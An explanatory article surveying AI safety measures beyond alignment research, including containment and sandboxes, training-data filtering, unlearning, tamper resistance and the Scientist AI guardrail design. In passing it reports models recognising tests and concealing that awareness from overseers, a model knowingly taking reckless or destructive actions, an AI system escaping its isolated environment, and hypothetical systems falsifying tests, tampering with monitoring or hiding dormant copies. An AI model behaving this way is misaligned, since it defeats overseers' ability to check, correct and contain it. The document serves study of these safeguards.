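# AI safety and security measures beyond alignment research: containment, verification and limits on capability

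## What the measures are and why alignment research may not be enough

AI safety is the field that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Most of its research is meant to improve AI systems themselves, by giving them the aims their developers intend, working out how they function inside, or supervising what they do. Developers and governments can also take measures that should still help if that research fails. A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a system, build it to answer questions without taking actions, or run it on computers with no connection to the outside world. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that software stays within stated bounds. Other measures govern what people do with a system, such as protecting it from theft, releasing it in stages, preparing to shut it down quickly, and limiting how much computing power anyone uses to build the next one.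 A single company can do most of this alone, but limiting everyone's computing power requires governments to take part, including some that do not trust one another.

### How developers make and run a model

Nearly every leading AI system is built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from over 30 countries, describes how developers make one. They first collect and filter a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number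 of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. Post-training then refines the model with further chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or answers that a computer can check. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware can run the model on new inputs, which engineers call inference. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the model can watch for abuse and cut people off. If it publishes the weights instead, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

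A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer's command line. The model writes the next step, the software carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A chatbot and an agent can use exactly the same weights and differ only in what their outputs can cause. Containment means limiting how an AI system can affect anything outside the place where it runs, and it works mainly on the scaffolding. Its most common form is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running a program or agent.

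### What alignment research can and cannot confirm

Alignment is research and training that tries to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In oversight, people or other models supervise a model's outputs, actions or written reasoning. All three have made progress, but it is hard to know whether they have succeeded.

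A model that behaves well because it has the intended aims may produce the same test results as one that behaves well because it has picked up signs that it is being tested. This worry used to be mostly theoretical, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos 5 model found significant rates of such awareness. The model did not always put this awareness into words, so overseers who read only its written reasoning would miss some of it. The same assessment found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

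That last finding supports interpretability, since it came from inside the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that many of the worries about current AI arise because researchers cannot see the mechanisms inside it, and so cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* sets out the argument for going further and treating interpretability as the final check, though its author no longer considers interpretability a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, having once thought it might be the only one. The argument is that a sophisticated deceptive system could say whatever its overseers hoped to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder.

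Anthropic has also become less confident in the safety of its own models, despite having full access to them. It rated the overall alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. When it later assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change is one step on a verbal scale, and the company still considers a catastrophe unlikely.

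The uncertainty grows for systems beyond human level. In a June 2026 interview summarised by Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds) could arrive within two to three years. Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman. Researchers also disagree about how hard the problem is. Anthropic's view is that the difficulty could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible", as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how the US government might run its own programme to build human-level AI.

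None of this shows that alignment will fail. The case for other safeguards rests on the weaker claim that nobody can yet confirm that a highly capable model is aligned. If that is right, at least some safeguards should work whether or not the model is aligned.

### Controlling what a system can do, or what it wants

The standard version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which divides the ways of controlling a very capable AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists his methods. Capability control includes boxing (physical or informational confinement), incentives (making the system depend on rewards that humans control), stunting (running it on inferior hardware or data) and tripwires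 (triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous). Motivation selection includes programming ethical rules directly, teaching the system to keep within certain constraints, giving it a procedure for finding better moral rules, and enhancing a mind that is already benign, such as a human one. Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* makes a similar distinction between an AI's motivations and the options available to it.

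The distinction between these measures and alignment is not completely clear. Incentives, unlike a locked door, depend on the system's motivations, because they work only if the system cares about the reward and expects to receive it.

Bostrom thought of capability control as a supplement to motivation selection. *The Central Argument Map*, a reconstruction of his book's argument on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website, even treats motivation selection as the only method with a chance of preventing a takeover. Bostrom's reasons are mostly about usefulness. A boxed system has to interact with the world somehow to benefit anyone. Stunting a system enough to make it safe may leave it useless, and a strong system may infer a great deal from little information. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a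 superintelligence, and meanwhile somebody less careful can build an unconstrained one. The guide also raises the possibility that this is too pessimistic, because a controlled system might do nearly as much useful work as an aligned one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

Alfonseca and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that nobody can guarantee containment even in principle. Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can do this for every program and input. Suppose a procedure, Harm(R, D), could always correctly determine whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and, once T stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly if T stops,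 so we could use Harm to solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

The logic is fine, but it proves less than the title suggests. Under the paper's definition, a system is containable only if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter, one that stops every harmful action of an arbitrary program without blocking any harmless ones. It does not rule out a guard that blocks too much, or a computer with no network connection. The result is a mathematical version of Bostrom's complaint about usefulness.

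Others would put containment first. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that AI must be contained or it may escape human control. His idea of containment goes well beyond sandboxes, since he also called for governments to license powerful systems. He now runs Microsoft's AI division and, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development*, wants developers to prioritize safety and containment before pursuing full alignment. But he considers the problem unsolved, writing in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that people will have to contain and align a self-improving system "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer.

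There is also a practical argument for this order. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) agree with Bostrom that containment is not a lasting solution, but they want it as a tool for developing systems that are safe for other reasons. An unsafe system might falsify its tests, tamper with the monitoring or leave dormant copies of itself in a device's firmware, and alignment researchers would then be working from corrupted evidence. They also infer from experience with software that developers are very unlikely to get alignment right on the first try, so early attempts need to be contained.

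The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom was asking what could keep a superintelligence safe indefinitely, while Babcock and colleagues, and to a large extent Suleyman, are asking what should be in place first. The main question is whether containment can hold against improving systems long enough for alignment research to catch up, and nobody knows the answer.

### Four threats

Alignment most directly addresses one threat, loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Five months later, an OpenAI system escaped from its isolated environment.

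Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Theft means that someone copies a model's weights and so escapes nearly every control that depends on the developer's own servers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a US research organisation, that stopping well-resourced thieves such as nation states may be impossible without government assistance. Racing is competition between companies or countries that pushes them to put speed before safety. It does no damage by itself, but it gives them a reason to do less to protect against the other dangers.

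No measure covers all four threats:

| Measure | Threats it mainly addresses | Where it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous knowledge out | Misuse, including misuse of stolen copies | Harm that needs no special knowledge |
| Systems that answer but do not act | Loss of control | People who act on harmful answers |
| Containment while a system runs | Loss of control | Copies running somewhere else |
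| Formal verification | Loss of control; theft, if the proof covers the software that guards the weights | Harms that the proof's terms leave out |
| Guarding the weights | Theft, and misuse by thieves | Misuse by paying customers |
| Staged release | Misuse | Accidents inside the company before release |
| Emergency shutdown (a prepared means of quickly throttling, suspending or stopping a system) | Loss of control; misuse of the developer's own service | Copies the developer does not run |
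| Limits on training compute, and pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it) | Racing, loss of control | Models that already exist |
| Compliance checking (finding out whether others keep to a limit) | Racing | Dangers that the agreed limit does not cover |

Some of these measures can make another threat worse. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the ability to slow AI down when safety requires it, but lists serious ways this could go wrong: ceding ground to authoritarian rivals, provoking a political backlash without improving safety, or letting progress build up and then reach a society that has not adapted to it. It says that even limited or temporary success would be worth having.

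### Five questions to ask of any measure

Someone who has to choose between such different things as a sandbox and a treaty needs a common way of judging them. Five questions do most of the work:

1. What does the measure assume about the model?
2. Does it weaken as models improve?
3. How does its failure show?
4. What does it cost?
5. Who must agree to it?

These measures rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Withholding a body of knowledge assumes that the model cannot reconstruct it, and a tripwire assumes that the model cannot find and disable the trigger. Both assumptions become less reliable as models become more capable. Even human searchers find serious flaws in ordinary sandboxes. Babcock and colleagues checked major virtualisation and sandboxing products against a public database of security flaws, and every one had a critical vulnerability that had been discovered within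 the previous two years. Keeping disconnected hardware in a guarded room should lose effectiveness more slowly, although a model might still persuade the people who work there.

Some failures are much easier to notice than others. A filter that blocks too much draws complaints within hours, but the theft of a model's weights or a system's bypassing of a tripwire may go undetected. Undetected failures are worse because people keep relying on the safeguard. The burden a safeguard places on its users can also reduce safety. Babcock and colleagues worry that a container could be so awkward to use that a researcher eventually breaks something security-critical to get around it.

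The fifth question separates measures a developer can start immediately from those that may take years of diplomacy. A company can sandbox its agents without anyone's permission, but a worldwide limit on training compute requires rival states to agree, and each will want some assurance that the others are complying.

People often call that assurance "verification", which causes confusion because computer scientists already use the word for something else. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets a written specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have used it in safety-critical work such as train scheduling, but Alfonseca and colleagues stress that it is available only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a "Designated Verification Project", where "verification" means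 technology for checking whether countries keep to an agreement that limits AI development, possibly through controls built into the chips. Compliance checking is a clearer name for that. An inspector can't learn from a flawless proof about a program whether a data centre abroad is running it, or from counting every chip there whether the software on them is safe.

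## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer can first limit a model before training, when it chooses the training data. A model that never learned much virology will be little help to someone building a biological weapon, however cleverly that person words the request. Leaving knowledge out is also one of the few safeguards that still work after someone publishes or steals the model's weights. The developer has four main options, which are to filter the training data, confine risky knowledge to parts of the network that it can delete later, try to remove the knowledge after training, or train the model so that the knowledge is hard to put back.

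Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both helpful and harmful applications. Virology that could help someone cause harm also helps people make vaccines. Every method of leaving such knowledge out therefore makes the model somewhat less useful, and a method's value depends on how easily someone can undo it.

### Filtering the training data

Training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers filter them with software. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a filter meant to keep out biology that could help with weapons. They first had a language model compile a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of those terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small neural network trained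 on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. It scored each document, and the pipeline removed those above a chosen threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

A filter can let hazardous text through or discard harmless text, and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The few hazardous documents it misses could matter more as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example. Hazardous passages also appear inside otherwise harmless documents. Bengio and colleagues add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that text on the internet is in many languages and that whether it is harmful can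 depend on context.

Filtering smaller pieces of text wastes less data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters (weights). When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed only tokens, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

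### How well ignorance holds up

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The strongest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% of those in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense, and high-school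 and college biology showed no apparent net loss.

The obvious way to attack a model with public weights is to fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard by retraining the model for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that the data is the scarce ingredient, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make. If so, filtering protects mainly against people who cannot assemble a good collection of hazardous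 text.

In some fields, the data a developer would leave out is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict the properties of proteins, and left all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data. The models became worse at predictions about viruses, with a greater loss in larger models, and stayed about as good at everything else. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, not on the pathogens of greatest concern. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or to the data.

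A filtered model can also regain some of the missing knowledge without retraining if the relevant text is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model connected to a search engine could fetch such passages itself, and most agents have a similar tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could find the passage too, so the model adds little. But they deliberately chose questions that a non-expert could answer easily from the abstract. They did not test whether a filtered model could guide a novice through papers that the novice cannot understand, which is the more worrying case.

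One remedy is to add circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when given the abstract. When the attackers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, no combination of defences worked.

### What developers do now

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers they surveyed had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. As an example of ordinary practice, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

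Anthropic has tested filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. In a medium-sized model, this lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. There was no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose. The effect was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, companies still rely on training models to refuse requests and on classifiers that screen inputs and outputs to control access to dual-use knowledge.

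Developers of biological models have gone further, and Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as the preferred safeguard for these models. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants) from its training data, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins.

Developers can filter training data without anyone's permission, so the method is easy to adopt but also to abuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that the same tools can remove any information somebody dislikes. Anyone who filters or manipulates a public dataset can also influence models built by other developers, who may not know that anything is missing.

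### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, so a developer that wants a version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for the public has to train twice. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to avoid the second training run by controlling which weights learn from which data.

Shilov and colleagues' version sets aside a small part of the network for the risky subject. Only that part learns from training examples labelled "risky". It is switched off for examples labelled "safe", so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Examples with no clear label train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia with biology as the risky subject, this method removed more knowledge of biology than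 filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes surprisingly well. Once the reserved part of the network has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mainly that part. With filtering, any text the filter misses trains the whole network.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, gives a network separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 models. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. When half the data had no labels, GRAM did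 much better than filtering. With its modules deleted, the GRAM model predicted the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered model.

These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones. They measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a proxy for what someone could do with the model. The attacker in the GRAM tests had only about half a million tokens to retrain with. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Some dual-use skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

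A more capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, an online discussion of the method, includes the reply that removal would still help, because the model would first have to take in millions of tokens of virology. That is a fair point about the effort required, but it means removal would only delay the model from gaining the knowledge, not prevent it permanently.

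### Why unlearning often only hides knowledge

In unlearning, researchers train a model on everything and then try to delete the dangerous knowledge, which would be much more convenient than keeping it out of the training data. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces random-looking activity inside the network while other text produces the same activity as before. The model then does badly on tests of the hazardous subject, but low scores alone don't prove that the knowledge is gone.

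Retraining a model briefly and measuring how fast the knowledge returns can show whether unlearning removed it. If the knowledge returns much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, most of it was still there. Rathi and Radford found that after unlearning with RMU, the model's error on medical text started very high but dropped almost as soon as retraining began. Filtered models improved more gradually. Roland and colleagues found that a small amount of retraining also undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes the model towards random guesses on the forbidden subject.

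Fine-tuning can sometimes restore removed knowledge even when the new training text doesn't contain it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books. After fine-tuning on text about other characters, it could produce the name Hermione Granger, which was not in that text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the models trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard by accident.

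These results fit an explanation from earlier research, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues: fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact underneath. Unlearning can also reveal what the developer wanted to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that infers which information the developer targeted by looking for prompts to which the model responds unusually. The attack works through the ordinary customer interface.

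### Making a released model hard to retrain

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to restore a missing ability. One way to increase it is to work against the ability throughout training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the discarded documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size. General ability declined little, though ability in biology declined somewhat more.

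The absolute numbers are less reassuring. The attacker needed about 2 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of what the model had read in training. They also differ enormously between studies:

| Study | Subject removed and model size | Retraining needed after RMU | After filtering documents | After the most resistant method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology, 254 million parameters | 13 million tokens | 85 to 92 million | 92 million (reserved weights; strict filtering did equally well) |
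| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, 1.8 billion | Taken as 1 | 1.5 times as much | 13 times as much (token removal) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, 1 billion | 0.15 million tokens, on a model already filtered | 0.10 million | 2.09 million (suppression during training) |

The studies used different data and different recovery targets, so their figures are hard to compare. Document filtering looks far stronger than unlearning in the first study and only slightly stronger in the second. Quoting a single number for how tamper-resistant filtering is could therefore mislead. Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models.

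Teaching the model falsehoods has not worked so far. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately wrong biology into the training data, hoping to hinder attackers. The false material slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Whether ignorance makes a model harder to align

Filtering might also interfere with alignment. A model trained on very little toxic language may be bad at recognising it, and so harder to train out of using it. The experiments in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) support this. Models trained with more toxic text classified toxicity better and represented it more distinctly internally. They produced more toxic output at first, but standard detoxification methods then worked better on them. With too much toxic text, the benefit could shrink.

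O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by separating knowledge from propensities. A model needs no special facts to be rude, so it can pick up rudeness from almost any text, and some exposure helps developers train against it. Precise facts about pathogens come from a small share of documents, and a model that never saw them cannot easily come up with them. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view, that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

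Rathi and Radford checked whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it barely knows. They trained their medical models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens filtered out of its training data refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Their explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to refuse only the dangerous part of it, since filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

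Text about AI raises a separate issue because it can change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

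This looks like the opposite of the toxicity result, though the toxic models also behaved worse until later training corrected them. The results differ on how much later training can repair. The big improvement came from adding good examples, not from deleting bad ones, which is the more useful finding for a developer. Deleting everything written about misaligned AI would also make a model less helpful to alignment researchers. The evidence so far favours filtering out hazardous facts and being much more cautious about filtering out examples of bad behaviour.

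*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes a compromise for dual-use science in which developers keep the hazardous sentences but put a special marker in front of each one during further training. The knowledge stays in the weights, so this offers less protection than removing the sentences would if the weights leave the developer's control.

### Whether filtering can work for cyber skills

Few people need advanced virology for their work, but millions write software, and attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as building it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that finding a vulnerability is the first step in both exploiting and patching it.

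Dangerous cyber knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary computing knowledge, even in the standard test for it. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters reviewed 128 of the test's questions and judged 20 of them harmless. One was about the command that changes a file's permissions, which any programmer might need to know. A developer that filtered training data until the model scored at chance would be removing basic computing knowledge. O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, considers it an open question how much offensive knowledge a filter could remove without making a model worse at ordinary software engineering. The tests of GRAM's cybersecurity module don't answer it, because they measured how well the model predicted papers on the subject, not whether it could break into computer systems.

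Anthropic has tried something related in its commercial models. It tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, ITPro reported. The model was more capable overall than its predecessor but about the same at cyber tasks, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, so the efforts may have limited its cyber gains. Anthropic deliberately left cyber-focused training out of Opus 5, but the model's cyber performance still rose, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic says much the same of Claude Sonnet 5 and thinks that model's cyber skills probably come from general ability.

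In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, but it turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, against 13. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, while exploiting one takes more specialised skill, so it makes sense that withholding training would affect exploitation more. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap in exploits as deliberate. The company evidently doesn't rely on it alone, since it also blocks Opus 5 from generating exploits. Mythos 5 was also the more capable model overall, which may explain some of the gap.

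## Building systems that answer questions but do not act

Filtering works poorly when dangerous knowledge is also everyday knowledge, as it is in programming. A developer can instead leave that knowledge in a system and limit what the system does with it. The simplest system of this kind only answers questions.

### Oracles, services and Aguirre's three properties

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Tool AI is a broader term for systems that offer information or options and leave the action to a person. For example, a navigation app suggests a route, but a person does the driving.

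In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, could together do what people want from a general AI. One service might translate documents while another designs circuits, and neither would need a long-term goal of its own. But if people connect a planning service directly to services that carry out plans, the combined system may behave like an agent even though no single part does.

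The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that developers avoid combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A protein-folding program is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but only drives. In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre says definitions of prohibited AI should be as clear-cut as possible. Autonomy is difficult to define this way because it comes in degrees. Computing power is easier to measure, and he makes it a core tool of enforcement.

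Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency in a similar way in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), and that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and greatly reduce the affordances.

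### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

The original design has two parts. A world model generates theories, each a set of cause-and-effect statements that might explain the data. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability that an answer Y to a question X is true. For data D and theories T, the ideal calculation is:

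P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Each theory assigns a probability to the answer, and the sum of these probabilities gives more weight to theories that the data support. Longer theories start with less weight, so ten extra bits of description divide a theory's initial weight by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this penalty to reduce the weight of theories with a hidden agenda, since an agenda would take many bits to describe.

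Nobody could add up every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the answer. Since each question has one correct probability given the data, more computing power should bring the network closer to it. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues think today's agents become more dangerous as computing power grows.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version and gives a formal argument for its safety. A Predictor estimates probabilities, either directly or with help from an Explainer. The Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

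This version would change both the training data and the training signal. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. LawZero would first relabel the text, marking measurements and proven theorems as facts and almost everything else as a record that somebody said something. The Predictor would then have to estimate whether each recorded claim is true.

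Training would then score the Predictor only against this fixed dataset, never by what happens after people read its answers. LawZero calls this consequence-invariance. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer, but training never rewards it for causing a preferred result.

### One decision in numbers

The Predictor would also serve as a guardrail on its own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the surrounding software queries the Predictor for two more probabilities: the chance of harm if the software releases the answer, and the chance of the same harm if it doesn't. LawZero supposes the first is 30%, which is far too high, so the software withholds the answer.

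Some invented numbers show how theories could lead to that 30%. Suppose the system considers two theories about the user:

| Theory | Weight | Harm if released | Harm if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user plans to make the toxin | 40% | 72% | 2.5% |
| The user is only studying it | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 30% | 1% |

The rule in the 2026 paper compares the odds of harm, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Releasing the answer gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and withholding it gives 0.01/0.99, or 0.01. The first is about 42 times the second, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 3.75. The software withholds the answer if the logarithm reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5, for example, blocks any answer that would raise the odds of harm by about 65% or more.

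The rule can release an answer that adds more risk than one it blocks. The software would release an answer that raised the chance of harm from 25% to 30%, because the logarithm would be only 0.25. It would block an answer that raised the risk of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000, because the logarithm would be 2.3. Ten answers that each scored 0.4 would also all pass, but if their effects added up, the odds of harm would rise about 55-fold. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would need to limit the total risk as well, and leave the method to future work. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true in an emergency.

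The same approach could guard a separate agent by checking its proposed actions instead of answers. In the 2025 design, the world model first lists plausible interpretations of a safety rule. The inference machine then estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one of them, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability passes a threshold. The guardrail is therefore more likely to block an action when the rule is vague. But Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, so it would have to improve as agents do.

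### The argument that training will not produce hidden goals

A Predictor could still acquire a goal by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability of this:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and that C should be modest because nothing in the training signal favours those mistakes.

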